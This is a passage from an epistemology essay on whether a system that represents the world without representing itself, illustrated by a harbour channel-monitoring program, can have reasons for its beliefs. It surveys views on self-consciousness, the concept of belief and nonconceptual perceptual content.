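# Can a system that represents the world without representing itself have reasons for its beliefs?

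## What it means to have a reason for a belief

In epistemology, a reason for a belief is something that counts in favour of holding it. Wet streets, for example, are a reason to believe that it has rained. People who respond to this reason can usually also recognise that they believe it has rained, that the wet streets are their evidence, and that a street-cleaning lorry would have left the same puddles. Philosophers disagree about whether responding to reasons depends on this ability to think about oneself and one's beliefs. If it does, the beliefs of a system that represents only the world around it have causes but no reasons, however closely the system tracks that world.

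Suppose a harbour runs a program that takes in pictures from a dozen cameras along the shore. From these it keeps one list of vessels, with the position, heading, speed and length of each, and another for wind, rain and visibility. It uses both lists to calculate the probability that the shipping channel is blocked, and turns on a red light at the harbour mouth when that probability passes 0.9. One morning a 200-metre ore carrier loses its steering and swings across the channel. The probability rises from 0.03 to 0.97 within a minute, and drops again when tugs pull the ship straight. The program has variables for ships, squalls and buoys, but none for itself or for cameras, computers or estimates.

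Does the program have a reason to believe that the channel is blocked, or does the ship only cause a number to rise? A harbour pilot who sees the carrier from her window and concludes that the channel is blocked has a reason for her belief. A barometer has no reason to point to "rain", because air pressure simply pushes the needle. The program resembles the pilot in that it combines several kinds of information and corrects itself when they change, but like the barometer, it has no thought about what it is doing.

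### States about the world and states about states

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The entry that puts the ore carrier at the second buoy and the pilot's memory that the tide turns at noon are both representations. A belief is a representation that its holder treats as true. According to Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons I*, part of a belief's role is to make what one believes eligible as a premise for further reasoning. The pilot will conclude that the noon ferry has to wait if she believes that the channel is blocked, but not if she only wonders whether it is. The program's 0.97 plays a similar role when it turns on the light.

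Whether that makes it a belief is open to dispute. On Daniel Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and desires if it helps to describe its behaviour in those terms, so even a thermostat may have them. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó 2023) argues that this view is too generous for questions about rationality, since one can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning a mind. The paper gives the example of a woman catching a ball. To explain why she catches it, one has to mention where she sees it and that she wants it, but physiology is enough to explain why one muscle in her forearm tightens. Only the first kind of explanation bears on whether she is rational. It is not obvious which kind the red light requires. But the program can't have reasons for its beliefs unless it has beliefs, so it makes sense to grant, for the sake of argument, that its estimate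 is one.

All the program's entries are first-order states, meaning that they represent things in the world, such as a ship in a channel, and not other mental states. The pilot's belief that the channel is blocked is also first-order. A higher-order state, or metarepresentation, represents another representation as a representation. The pilot has one when she thinks that she believes the channel is blocked, or that the harbour master wrongly thinks it is clear. If an engineer makes the program keep its last ten estimates to smooth out sudden jumps, the stored numbers still represent only the channel, at ten earlier moments. To have a higher-order state, the program would need to represent one of those numbers as an estimate, something that could have been wrong even with the channel exactly as it was.

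Self-ascription means attributing a state or property to oneself, knowing that it is oneself. The pilot's thought "I am late" is a self-ascription, though it isn't about representations. Her thought about the harbour master is higher-order but isn't a self-ascription, because it attributes nothing to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) retells John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had already believed that a certain person was making a mess, and that person was Perry, but he stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess". (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that such cases reveal any deep link between self-consciousness and action, but we can distinguish Perry's two beliefs without settling that question.) The harbour program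 could end up in Perry's position. If someone loads the port's equipment list into its data, with an entry that the computer in the north tower is overheating, and the program runs on that computer, then it has information about itself but has ascribed nothing to itself.

Giving the system a special name for itself would not be enough either. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined people who each have the letter A printed on the inside of the wrist and use "A" to report their own actions. Whoever says "A" refers to himself or herself, but Anscombe argued that these people might report A's actions just as they would report anyone's, without thinking of them as their own. An engineer could likewise add a variable that always refers to the machine running the program, and it would still be an open question whether the program ascribes anything to itself.

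### Three things called "having a reason"

"She has a reason to believe it" can mean that some fact favours the belief. Philosophers call such a fact a normative reason, and it favours the belief whether or not anyone is aware of it. *Reasons and motivation* (Parfit 1997) gives an example about action, in which the fact that the canal is frozen is a reason not to jump in, even for someone who has not noticed the ice. Similarly, the ore carrier across the channel is a reason to believe that the channel is blocked, even in thick fog with every camera off.

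Having a reason for a belief can also mean that the reason is available to the believer, in which case it is a possessed reason. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* distinguishes, for both action and belief, between there being a reason for someone and that person having it. In Bernard Williams's example, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets petrol and tonic, which looks the same. There is a conclusive reason for him not to drink it, but he doesn't have that reason. According to Sylvan, having a reason requires access to the fact and some sensitivity to what it supports. Someone may know every axiom from which a theorem follows and still not possess those axioms as a reason to believe the theorem if the proof is far beyond her.

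Having a reason can also mean believing something for that reason. It is then the person's operative reason, which writers on action usually call a motivating reason. Suppose the pilot can see the carrier clearly, but she had already made up her mind because a horoscope warned of obstacles, and she gives the view no thought. She has an excellent reason for her belief, but it isn't why she believes. Similarly, if a technician has typed 0.97 over the program's estimate by hand, the number isn't based on the pictures of the carrier, even if they are in memory.

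Another use of "reason" causes much of the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that merely explain an action, without favouring it or motivating the agent. In this sense, the reason the needle dropped is that the pressure fell. Those who think the program is only caused to believe can grant that the carrier explains the 0.97 and also favours the belief, but they deny that the program believes *for* that reason.

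*Reasons for Belief* (Ginsborg 2006) discusses John McDowell's example of a skilled cyclist who adjusts her balance as the camber of the road changes. The camber both triggers and justifies the adjustment, as anyone who knows the mechanics can see. But the cyclist normally doesn't know the mechanics, and doesn't respond to the camber as a reason. Ginsborg concludes that a person can have a reason in the external sense that something justifies her response, without having, or taking herself to have, any reason of her own. She also distinguishes two senses in which a reason can be the subject's own.

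So there is a normative reason for the program's belief, because a fact favours it. But we learn very little about the program from this, since the same fact favours the same belief for anyone who can hold it. The dispute is about whether the program possesses that reason and whether it is the program's operative reason.

Whether the program possesses a reason depends largely on what sensitivity requires. Sylvan thinks the subject must treat the fact like a reason, which means being disposed to think in the ways that would be appropriate if it were one. He considers it overintellectual to demand that she also see the fact as a reason, or even have the concept of a reason. But she must treat the fact this way aptly, getting it right through competence. A faulty version of the program whose estimate jumped whenever a gull sat on the lens might be correct on the morning of the accident by luck.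 The working version, which can tell a ship lying across the channel from the same ship passing along it, comes much closer to meeting Sylvan's condition. A sceptic will reply that this condition requires dispositions to *think*, and that nobody has yet shown that the program thinks. The operative reason raises a parallel worry. The program's estimate would fall if the ship were removed, so it does depend on the ship, but a barometer's needle depends on the air in the same way.

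Illusions are a harder case, because a response can seem sensible even when the fact that would justify it is missing. Suppose a mirage makes a ship appear in an empty channel, and the harbour program's estimate rises. There is no ship to serve as a reason, yet the response looks as sensible as it would if there were one. Mark Schroeder would say that a subject in this position has a subjective reason, an apparent fact that need not be real. Errol Lord would look for a real fact to serve as the reason, such as the fact that the scene looks a certain way. The choice between these views matters for a system without self-representation because, as Sylvan points out, the only real facts that could serve as reasons in an extreme hallucination are facts about the subject's own mind. The harbour program has no access to such facts. Sylvan adds that the hallucinating subject does not seem to rely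 on them either. Many epistemologists hold that reasons for belief are always mental states, never facts about ships or streets. Without a further argument, this view does not require self-representation, since a subject can be in a mental state and draw conclusions from it without representing that it is in that state.

### Three kinds of self-representation

The phrase "without representing itself" is also ambiguous. A system might represent its own body or location, its own beliefs, or its evidence as evidence. Small changes to the harbour program show that a system could do any one of these without the others.

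If the program steers a survey launch, it needs an entry for the launch's own hull to avoid collisions, and that entry affects the rudder in a way no other entry does. The program now represents the launch's body and its place on the chart, but it still doesn't represent estimates or evidence. Human perception may involve less representation of one's own body and place than one would expect. Some philosophers think that when I see a wall in front of me, my body figures in the experience as the point from which I see. Others hold that vision presents the wall simply as *ahead*, without specifying what it is ahead of.

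Suppose the program stays ashore and has a log of its own estimates, marked as estimates. The log lists "blocked" at 06:10 as wrong and "clear" at 06:40 as right. The program now represents its beliefs, but not where it is or what it is made of. Anscombe describes a similar human case, in which a person in a sensory-deprivation tank, anaesthetised and suffering from amnesia, can still wonder "How did I get into this mess?" The log need not mention evidence either. A person can be sure that the last ferry leaves at eleven, and know that they are sure, after forgetting where they got the belief.

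A program with neither hull nor log could still have a table of how far to trust each camera. Camera 4 gives inaccurate distances in fog, so the program gives its reports less weight until the weather clears. That entry is about the reliability of a piece of evidence, not about a ship or any of the program's beliefs. It is debatable whether a bare number next to each camera represents evidence *as* evidence or is only another setting that alters the output. Melis and Monsó maintain that a subject can think that a source is unreliable without thinking about its own thoughts. Everyday human answers obscure the difference between thinking about evidence and thinking about one's own beliefs. In Melis and Monsó's imaginary example, someone asks Bill why he believes that the rail strike is off, and he replies that he heard on the BBC that the workers' demands had been met. His reply rests on a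 thought of the form "I believe this because of that", which is about both a belief and the evidence for it.

So success of one kind is poor evidence of success of another kind. For example, the launch could avoid ships for years without ever being able to doubt a camera.

### The main answers

Tyler Burge and Christine Korsgaard, among others, hold that full rationality requires self-consciousness, including the ability to think about one's own attitudes and ask whether one has reason to keep them. Hilary Kornblith replies that beliefs can respond to reasons without any reflection on those beliefs. John McDowell holds that an experience can be a subject's reason for a belief only if the experience has conceptual content. Defenders of pre-reflective self-awareness, such as Dan Zahavi, hold that every conscious experience involves an implicit awareness of oneself as its subject. Melis and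 Monsó distinguish unreflective from reflective responsiveness to evidence, and hold that even the reflective kind requires thoughts about evidence but not about one's own thoughts.

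## The view that reasons require self-consciousness

Philosophers who answer no hold that only a subject who can think about itself or its own mind can base a belief on a reason. They can admit that the harbour program tracks the carrier, corrects itself and turns on the light at the right moment. They disagree about what else is needed for a belief to be based on a reason. Some say it is language and a concept of belief, while others say it is the ability to step back from an inclination, or first-person knowledge of what one believes. They argue for these requirements separately, so a flaw in one argument does not refute the others.

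### Knowing that one's own reports are reliable

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Wilfrid Sellars asks what makes a simple observation report, such as "This is green", an expression of knowledge. The speaker doesn't infer the report from anything else, yet it has authority: it deserves to be believed. Empiricists traditionally traced this authority to an inner episode of awareness that needs no further support. Sellars calls this view the Myth of the Given. He thinks noticing that something is green requires already having the concept of green, which people acquire only through long training in a language.

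He then considers what the philosopher H. H. Price called the "thermometer view". On this view, "This is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker has a reliable tendency to say it when she looks at green things in standard conditions. The harbour program's red light would qualify on the same terms. Sellars thinks that this view can explain why the report has authority, since anyone who hears a reliable speaker can infer that something green is there. But he adds that the speaker must recognise this authority herself. His argument is as follows:

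- A report expresses knowledge only if it has authority and the person who makes it recognises that authority.
- The authority of "This is green" lies in the fact that one can infer from it that something green is present.
- To recognise the authority, the speaker must be able to draw this inference. That takes the concepts of green, of saying "This is green", and of standard viewing conditions.
- Therefore, only someone who knows that her own reports are reliable signs of green things can know by looking that something is green.

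The harbour master can reason from the red light to a blocked channel because he knows how the system behaves. The program can't, because it has no information about its own light as a signal. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge places it in a "logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say and are able to justify it. (McDowell later applied this idea to perceptual experience.)

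This may look circular. The pilot knows that a buoy is green only if she knows that her reports of green are reliable, and she could only have learned that from earlier observations, which would also have required her to know that she was reliable. Sellars replies that she need not have known the earlier facts at the time. As a child she said "green" in front of green things out of trained habit. She now remembers that those things were green, and this memory is her evidence that she is reliable. The reply removes the circle, but it requires the child to take in and store accurate information about green things before she knows anything about them by looking. That is very close to what his opponents would call having beliefs based on what one sees.

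It is also unclear why the speaker must recognise the authority of her report. When he sets out the traditional picture, Sellars notes that a statement may express conviction, but hardly knowledge, if making it has no connection to its authority. This requirement is plausible because it rules out lucky guesses, but a reliable causal process also meets it. The red light comes on because the cameras pick up the ship, and that is also why the light deserves trust. To exclude the program, one must add that the connection has to depend on the speaker's own understanding, and a defender of the thermometer view denies this. The argument is also about knowledge, and people often have reasons for beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

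### Surprise and the concept of belief

So far we have assumed, for the sake of argument, that the program's estimate is a belief. Donald Davidson would reject this assumption. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), he argues that only creatures with language have propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case.

Davidson discusses Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. It is natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree nearby, and Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. He also doubts that the dog has enough general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, for any of its beliefs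 to be about a tree. He admits that we explain animals' behaviour well by attributing beliefs to them, but someone who doesn't know how a heat-seeking missile works might explain its movements just as well by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. He thinks the points about the dog suggest only that there can't be much thought without language.

His main argument is about surprise. Suppose a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. According to Davidson, he could be startled without noticing anything about his beliefs, but he could not be surprised. To be surprised, he must be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. The argument can be set out like this:

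- Having any propositional attitude requires having a general stock of beliefs.
- Anyone with such a stock of beliefs is sometimes open to surprise about whether they are correct.
- Surprise of this sort involves believing that an earlier belief of one's own was false, and this takes the concept of belief.
- To have the concept of belief, one must grasp that there is an objective truth which beliefs can miss, and only creatures that communicate in language grasp this.
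- Therefore, only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson claims that having beliefs requires having some beliefs about beliefs, but not thinking about them whenever one believes something. He supports the step to language with an analogy. Someone bolted to the earth could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because judging distance takes a second bearing from another place. Similarly, he suggests, a creature gets the idea of a world independent of its own beliefs by comparing its view of an object with another speaker's. He admits that he can't show that this is the only way. But even without the step to language, his view implies that a system with no concept of belief would have no beliefs, and so no reasons for them.

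Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), distinguishes three senses of "concept of belief". In the strongest, one has the concept only if one understands that other people can have false beliefs. To test this, psychologists have a child watch someone put a toy away and leave the room. Another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Most developmental psychologists think that children fail such tests until about the age of four. But two- and three-year-olds already tell us what they think and want, so it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. Other psychologists hold that children understand false beliefs before they can speak properly, and cite experiments with fifteen-month-olds. If they are right, which is contested, the concept of belief doesn't require language. So on either interpretation, one of Davidson's premises is false.

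In the weakest sense, having the concept of belief means understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks this sense fits Davidson's text best, because Davidson explains the concept in terms of objective truth and surprise. But infants seem to be surprised long before they can talk. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys, which never learn to speak, also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

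In an intermediate sense, having the concept of belief means being able to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Some primates seem to do a little of this, since they take account of what a rival can see. Roskies grants that there is no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs as such, and that doing so may require language. But she finds no argument in Davidson that a creature must attribute beliefs to have them. She suspects that his conclusion seems convincing because "concept of belief" changes meaning during the argument. Believing plausibly requires the concept in the weak sense, and having the concept in the strong sense plausibly requires language, but it doesn't follow that believing requires language.

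Other critics agree that Davidson's argument fails. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls his defence of his premises too compressed and unconvincing. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also rejects the claim that belief requires the concept of belief, but finds more value in his points about concepts and networks of beliefs. In a commentary on Roskies, Pompe-Alama suggests that philosophers overrate the role of language in thinking because they are preoccupied with how their own thinking feels.

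Still, when an infant looks longer at a toy, this suggests that the scene didn't match her expectation, but not that she was surprised in Davidson's sense, which would require her to think "I was wrong". Roskies holds that if the infant trusts her eyes over her expectation, she has in effect recognised that belief and reality can differ. If that is enough, the harbour program could easily meet Davidson's requirement by predicting where the carrier will be in ten seconds, comparing the prediction with the next picture, and relying on the picture if they differ. The requirement would then exclude very little. If more is needed, the infants may not meet the requirement either, but then we need an argument that believers must meet it.

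Rowlands and Monsó argue in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers* that surprise needs only a mismatch between expectation and perception. They describe a dog called Hugo who goes outside at night, sees a large bullfrog on the patio and freezes for half a minute. Hugo expected the patio to be much as usual, and he now perceives something there. Both the expectation and the perception are about the patio. A mechanism can detect that they conflict without representing either as a belief, and on this account surprise is what detecting the conflict feels like. Rowlands and Monsó say that Davidson confuses being aware of what one believes, which is some fact about the world, with being aware of the belief itself.

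A defender of Davidson might reply that Hugo can't tell from a mismatch whether he was wrong or the world has changed. The man with the empty pocket can wonder whether he ever had the coin or someone has stolen it. But he can settle this with thoughts about coins, by concluding either that there was no coin in his pocket this morning or that there was one and it has gone. The harbour program could correct its list of past ship positions in the same way. It still couldn't think of an old entry as its own mistake, so it couldn't wonder how it came to be wrong or whether it has made the same mistake elsewhere.

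This ability would be useful, but it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a creature is using it. Davidson discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, an imaginary superdog from another planet who has no language and has never met another creature. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal, hammers it and finds that it won't bend. He tries again more carefully, then sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs, and Davidson agrees that Arthur must have reflective thoughts *if* he is surprised. But Arthur could have spent the fifteen minutes thinking about metal rather than about his beliefs, and concluded that this one needs more heat.

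### Stepping back from an inclination

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard describes having a powerful impulse to believe what she perceives. Once she notices the impulse, she no longer automatically follows it, and she can ask whether the perception is really a reason to believe. On her view, a reason is a consideration that survives this kind of reflection. If so, a creature that can't notice its own inclinations to believe can't reflect on them in this way, and so it has no reasons for its beliefs.

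Rowlands and Monsó quote a later passage in which she draws the same contrast for action. A frightened animal may be conscious of something as fearful and flee from it. A rational animal is also conscious that it is afraid and that its fear inclines it to flee. This gives it "reflective distance" from the fear, so it can ask whether it ought to flee. Similarly, the harbour pilot might see a dark shape through fog, notice that she is inclined to think the channel is blocked, and decide to wait for a clearer view. She need not reflect like this every time she forms a belief, as long as she is able to.

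According to Rowlands and Monsó, such accounts make an error they call "premature meta-articulation", which is explaining a mental capacity by thoughts about mental states when no such thoughts are needed. They also object that reflection can't give a person control over motives that would otherwise control her, as Korsgaard wants it to, because a judgement about her motives might control her just as much. If she controls that judgement, we still have to explain how, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see how it gives her control over anything else. They think a mechanism that turns beliefs and desires into plans, and responds to reasons in doing so, could explain control without reflection.

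The same problem arises for belief. When the pilot asks whether the dark shape is good evidence, her answer is itself a judgement. If she must step back from every judgement, she faces a regress, but if she can make this one for a reason without stepping back from it, then reasons don't always depend on stepping back. A defender can answer that she only needs to be *able* to step back from each judgement. That avoids the regress, but it leaves unclear what the ability contributes when she doesn't use it.

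Korsgaard's view is also harder to accept for belief than for action. A person can perhaps make an aim her own by reflecting on it and endorsing it, but the pilot doesn't make the sight of a ship into evidence by endorsing it. She finds out whether it is evidence, and it would have been equally good evidence if she had never asked. Reflection therefore seems to be a way of checking reasons, not of creating them. Korsgaard's defenders can reply that a fact may favour a belief without being the subject's own reason, and that only a subject who can take the fact as a reason has it as her own, but the second claim is what the argument was supposed to prove.

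Many critics consider the demand over-intellectual because it seems to deny reasons to young children. A fourteen-month-old sees her father hide a toy bear under a blanket, and lifts the blanket. She seems to have a good reason to think the bear is there, but she probably can't ask herself whether she should trust her eyes. Rowlands and Monsó make a similar point about emotions. A little dog that fears a big dog doesn't have to judge that the big dog is worth fearing. Its fear only has to track this claim, which means that the fear is misguided unless the claim is true. Likewise, the child's belief might track the claim that she has good evidence, even if she makes no judgement about evidence.

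But having a reason must involve more than tracking. A barometer's needle that points to "rain" is misleading unless the air pressure has dropped, so the needle tracks a claim about air pressure in much the same sense. The example of the little dog shows that we shouldn't require a judgement merely because a response would be misguided if the judgement were false, but it doesn't settle what the child has that the barometer lacks.

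### Knowing that one believes

Matthew Boyle and Sebastian Rödl hold that self-consciousness is part of belief itself. On Boyle's view, when a rational adult believes something and knows that she believes it, she is not in two states, one of which causes the other. She is in a single state that includes her awareness of it. So she doesn't have to step back from a belief to find out that she has it. Eric Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, argues for a similar conclusion:

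- Anyone who believes something is able to assert it honestly.
- Anyone who is able to assert it honestly is also able to avow the belief. This means saying "I believe it" with authority, and without relying on evidence about oneself.
- Anyone who is able to avow the belief can act in light of the fact that she has it, and to be able to do this is to know that she has it.
- Therefore, nobody can believe something without knowing that she believes it.

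Self-deception looks like a counterexample. Marcus imagines two painters, the famous Alfred and his unsuccessful brother William. When Alfred disappears from public view, galleries take an interest in William. Deep down, William believes that they only want to find Alfred, but he angrily insists to his friends that his own work has at last won recognition. Marcus says that William can still honestly assert the truth but that dread stops him, just as a swarm of bees might stop a student who can ace a logic exam from doing so. As evidence, he notes that it would be odd to say, "I know Alma believes it, but how can she say so?" We would take the speaker to be asking whether something was stopping her.

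The link with reasons comes from Marcus's account of which states are beliefs. He counts a state as a belief only if it makes sense to ask "Why do you believe it?", meaning what reasons the believer has for thinking it true. Someone who steps back from a floor-to-ceiling window out of visceral fear may not believe that she will fall, and it would make no sense to ask for her evidence. Similarly, implicit biases may be causally sensitive to evidence, but the person doesn't hold them *on the basis of* evidence. A sceptic could say the same about the harbour program's states.

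Marcus also tries to explain why belief should bring self-knowledge. He proposes that to believe something is to view it as what one ought to believe. When the pilot says "I believe the channel is blocked", she is expressing her view that this is what she ought to believe, so she doesn't need to observe herself.

Marcus's demand differs from the others because better records would not meet it. An engineer could make the harbour program record how often its red light had been right, which would give it some of the information Sellars requires, though not the language. The engineer could also make it hold back doubtful estimates and recheck them before acting, which would resemble Korsgaard's reflection. But the program would still learn about its estimates by looking them up, and Marcus holds that a person's knowledge of her own beliefs doesn't rest on observation or evidence.

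The weak point is the claim that believers can honestly assert what they believe. The question of how Alma can say what she believes sounds odd because Alma can talk. If someone told us that a fourteen-month-old believes her bear is under the blanket, we might well ask how she could say so, and the answer would be that she can't. Marcus accepts that very young children and animals don't have beliefs in his sense. He says that his topic is the state we attribute to normal adults, and that if we assumed infants share it, self-knowledge would inevitably look optional. That is a fair way to explore the idea, but it leaves open whether the infant's state, whatever we call it, can be based on reasons.

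Roskies raises a more general objection to the idea that a believer must be able to think of herself as one. To believe something about one's beliefs, one must already be able to believe things, so belief seems to come first. She allows that a rich form of theoretical rationality may require thinking of oneself as a believer, but she sees no clear argument that belief itself does. This objection has less force against Boyle, who doesn't think the believer has to add a second belief to the first. He would deny that we can fully describe adult belief without mentioning self-knowledge.

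### Whether human and animal belief differ in kind

Boyle has a reply to the charge that this view over-intellectualises belief. He holds that the capacity for reason transforms the whole mind, so that human belief is a different kind of state from animal belief. He rejects the picture he calls additive, on which humans have the same kind of belief as other animals and can also reflect on it. Dogs and infants can therefore perceive, learn and expect things without being counterexamples, because the view concerns only rational belief. Marcus likewise accepts that terms such as "believes" apply to animals and very young children, but holds that they refer to different states in those cases.

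At fourteen months and again at five, a child looks for her bear under the blanket because she saw her father put it there, and she looks somewhere else if she sees him move it. But at five she can also say why she thinks the bear is there, and her father can ask her whether she really saw it or only hopes so. On the additive picture, she has gained new abilities to use on the same sort of belief, while on Boyle's she now has a different sort of belief. Both pictures fit what she does at each age, so more observations of this kind are unlikely to decide between them.

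Even if Boyle is right about the difference, it doesn't follow that only the five-year-old has reasons. Human and animal belief could be two kinds of state that both rest on reasons, in different ways. To rule this out, one would have to show that the younger child's expectation is merely an effect of what she saw. Marcus's example of the window is not much help, because the visceral fear can persist even when the person knows that the glass will hold, while the child stops expecting to find the bear under the blanket as soon as she sees it somewhere else.

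## Whether perception without concepts can give reasons

The child looks for her bear under the blanket because of what she saw, so whether she has a reason to expect it there depends partly on how seeing something can give anyone a reason to believe it. Many beliefs rest on other beliefs. The pilot concludes that the ferry will be late because she believes that the channel is blocked, but she believes this because she looked out of the window. If what she sees can be her reason only because she has concepts for it, then a creature without such concepts gets no reasons from looking.

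In this debate, a concept is a component of what someone can judge or believe. In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, Peacocke (2001) distinguishes concepts using a test from Gottlob Frege. Someone can rationally judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond, even though these are the same shape, so "square" and "regular diamond" express different concepts.

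The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* describes a range of views about what it takes to have a concept. On the least demanding view, anyone who can tell ships from other things has the concept of a ship. On the most demanding, they must also be able to justify judging that something is a ship. The harbour program has the concept on the first view but not on the second. So if someone argues that reasons require concepts, we need to know which view of concepts they assume before we can apply their conclusion to the program.

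### Seeing more than one has concepts for

Gareth Evans introduced nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). On his account, perception puts us in informational states, which carry content about the world even if we lack the concepts needed to specify it. These states don't depend on belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the direction of the arrowheads on two equal lines makes one line look longer, even to a person who has just measured both. Informational states are also the input to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. A pilot's vision gives her detailed information about the outline and colour of a carrier, and she uses some of it when she judges that a ship is blocking the channel.

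Evans seems to have thought that this information is unconscious until it reaches the system that applies concepts, whereas most later philosophers use "nonconceptual content" for conscious experience. On his view, a creature with informational states but no concepts might take in a lot about its surroundings without experiencing any of it. The harbour program could have informational states in Evans's sense even if it sees nothing.

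Philosophers have given several arguments for nonconceptual content. Evans asked whether we really have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. A person who compares two slightly different red chips can see that they differ, though "red" may be the only colour concept she has for either. Tim Crane appeals to the waterfall illusion, in which a still object seems to be both moving and not moving to someone who has just been watching a waterfall. Crane argues that the experience has a contradictory content, which no belief could have. This argument is less secure than the one about shades, because it requires showing that the illusion presents a real contradiction and that nobody can believe one.

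Peacocke adds an argument about learning. Suppose a girl is learning the concept of a pyramid from examples. Her experience of a pyramid must be enough to make it rational for her to apply the concept, or she couldn't learn it in this way. But the experience can't already include the concept, because then she would have nothing to learn. Even if she sees the pyramid through simpler concepts, such as those of a triangle and a point, she presumably had to learn some of those by looking too. Unless a great many concepts are innate, the process must start with experiences that don't depend on concepts.

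Peacocke came to regard the argument from animals and infants as the most important. A dog sees a wall at a certain distance and angle, and it seems natural to say that the dog sees the wall in the same sense as its owner does. If the dog has few concepts or none, the content they share must be nonconceptual. McDowell accepts that animals perceive their surroundings and are not mere automata, but denies that they have experiences in the same sense as we do. His denial is hard to test by watching how animals behave, as is Boyle's claim that human belief is a different kind of state from animal belief.

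Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, points out that the argument about shades proves less than many philosophers have thought. It shows at most that perceptual *states* are nonconceptual, meaning that someone can be in them without having the concepts that specify their content. It doesn't follow that perceptual *contents* are nonconceptual, meaning that they are of a different kind from the contents of beliefs. Similarly, a person can copy a sentence in a language she can't read, and it is still the same kind of sentence a fluent speaker would write.

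This distinction affects how perception could justify belief. Suppose a man sees that his cup is yellow. If seeing and believing have the same kind of content, he can take over the content of what he sees and believe it. Heck calls this the importation model, and notes that it doesn't require the man to infer anything from a judgement about his own experience. If the contents differ in kind, we need some other explanation. But if belief requires concepts, a creature without concepts couldn't take over the content into a belief, even if it could be in the same perceptual state as the man.

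José Luis Bermúdez doubts that we can separate states from contents in this way. If perception and belief have the same kind of content, he asks, why should only belief require concepts? Josefa Toribio argues that a description of a state's content must be faithful to how the creature itself apprehends the world, so we shouldn't attribute conceptual content to a creature without concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees. If they are right, defenders of nonconceptual perception have to explain how one kind of content can support another.

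### McDowell's and Brewer's objection

McDowell argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that they can't explain this. He is partly responding to Davidson, who held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. On Davidson's view, a sensation can cause the pilot to believe that the channel is blocked, but it can't justify her belief. McDowell thinks that this would cut off our beliefs from the world. If experience never gave us reasons, thinking would be a game played entirely among beliefs, and it would be a mystery how any of them could be *about* ships or channels. He agrees with Davidson, however, that a bare sensation can't be a reason. His objection to nonconceptual content runs roughly as follows:

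- An experience is a person's reason for a belief only if she can cite it in support of the belief and assess whether it does support it.
- She can cite and assess only what falls within the reach of her concepts.
- Something outside their reach may cause her belief, and may even explain why the belief is correct, but it is not a reason for which she believes.
- Experiences are sometimes reasons for which people believe. If someone asks why you think a box is square, "Because it looks that way" is a good answer.
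- Therefore, the content of experience is conceptual.

To support the third step, McDowell argues that a nonconceptual experience would be like the camber of the road in his example of the cyclist. It would help explain why the pilot believes that the channel is blocked, but it wouldn't be her reason for believing it.

If all experience is conceptual, McDowell has to explain how we can see shades that we have no names for. He replies that we can use the concept *that shade* while looking at the colour. Since a real concept must be usable in other thoughts, he adds that we must be able to recognise the shade for at least a short time after we stop seeing it.

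Diana Raffman points out that people can distinguish many more shades than they can remember. Someone who sees that two colour chips differ when they are side by side may be unable to tell which one she is looking at when she sees one alone a few seconds later. Peacocke adds that better memory wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody can *recognise* a shade on first seeing it, but the first experience of a shade is as specific as any later one. He accepts that we have concepts such as *that shade*, but thinks we have them because we see the colour, so they can't explain what seeing it consists in.

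Bill Brewer, who also thinks that experience is conceptual, replies that the experience doesn't have to come before the concept in the order of explanation, because to see the colour just *is* to have a content that includes the concept *that shade*. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, showing that people *can* form a concept for every shade they see would not show that they *need* the concept to see it. So the reply protects McDowell's view from the argument about shades, but gives no reason to accept that view.

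Brewer has his own argument that experience must be conceptual. He holds that a thinker must be able to recognise her reasons *as* reasons. If her experience has conceptual content, he thinks that this is straightforward, because having the experience already involves grasping how its content bears on other contents. If its content is nonconceptual, merely having the experience doesn't give her this understanding. She would have to reason about her own state of mind:

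- This state of mine has a certain feature.
- Any state with that feature is a reason to believe that the box is square.
- Therefore, I have a reason to believe that the box is square.

Peacocke agrees that this would be unacceptable as an account of how we recognise perceptual reasons. People rarely go through anything like it when they look at a box. The argument also matters for a system that represents only the world, because if perception is nonconceptual and Brewer is right, nobody can have a perceptual reason without thinking about her own mental states. His argument is less demanding if perception is conceptual, since a subject could then recognise her reason just by grasping contents about boxes.

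### How a shape could support a judgement

In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) argues that McDowell's objections work against some versions of Evans's idea but not all. Heck accepts that someone who says they believe a cup is yellow because of how it looks is giving a reason, not merely reporting a cause. But Heck denies that every state that plays a part in reasoning must have conceptual content, and so holds that an experience without such content can be rationally related to a belief that has it.

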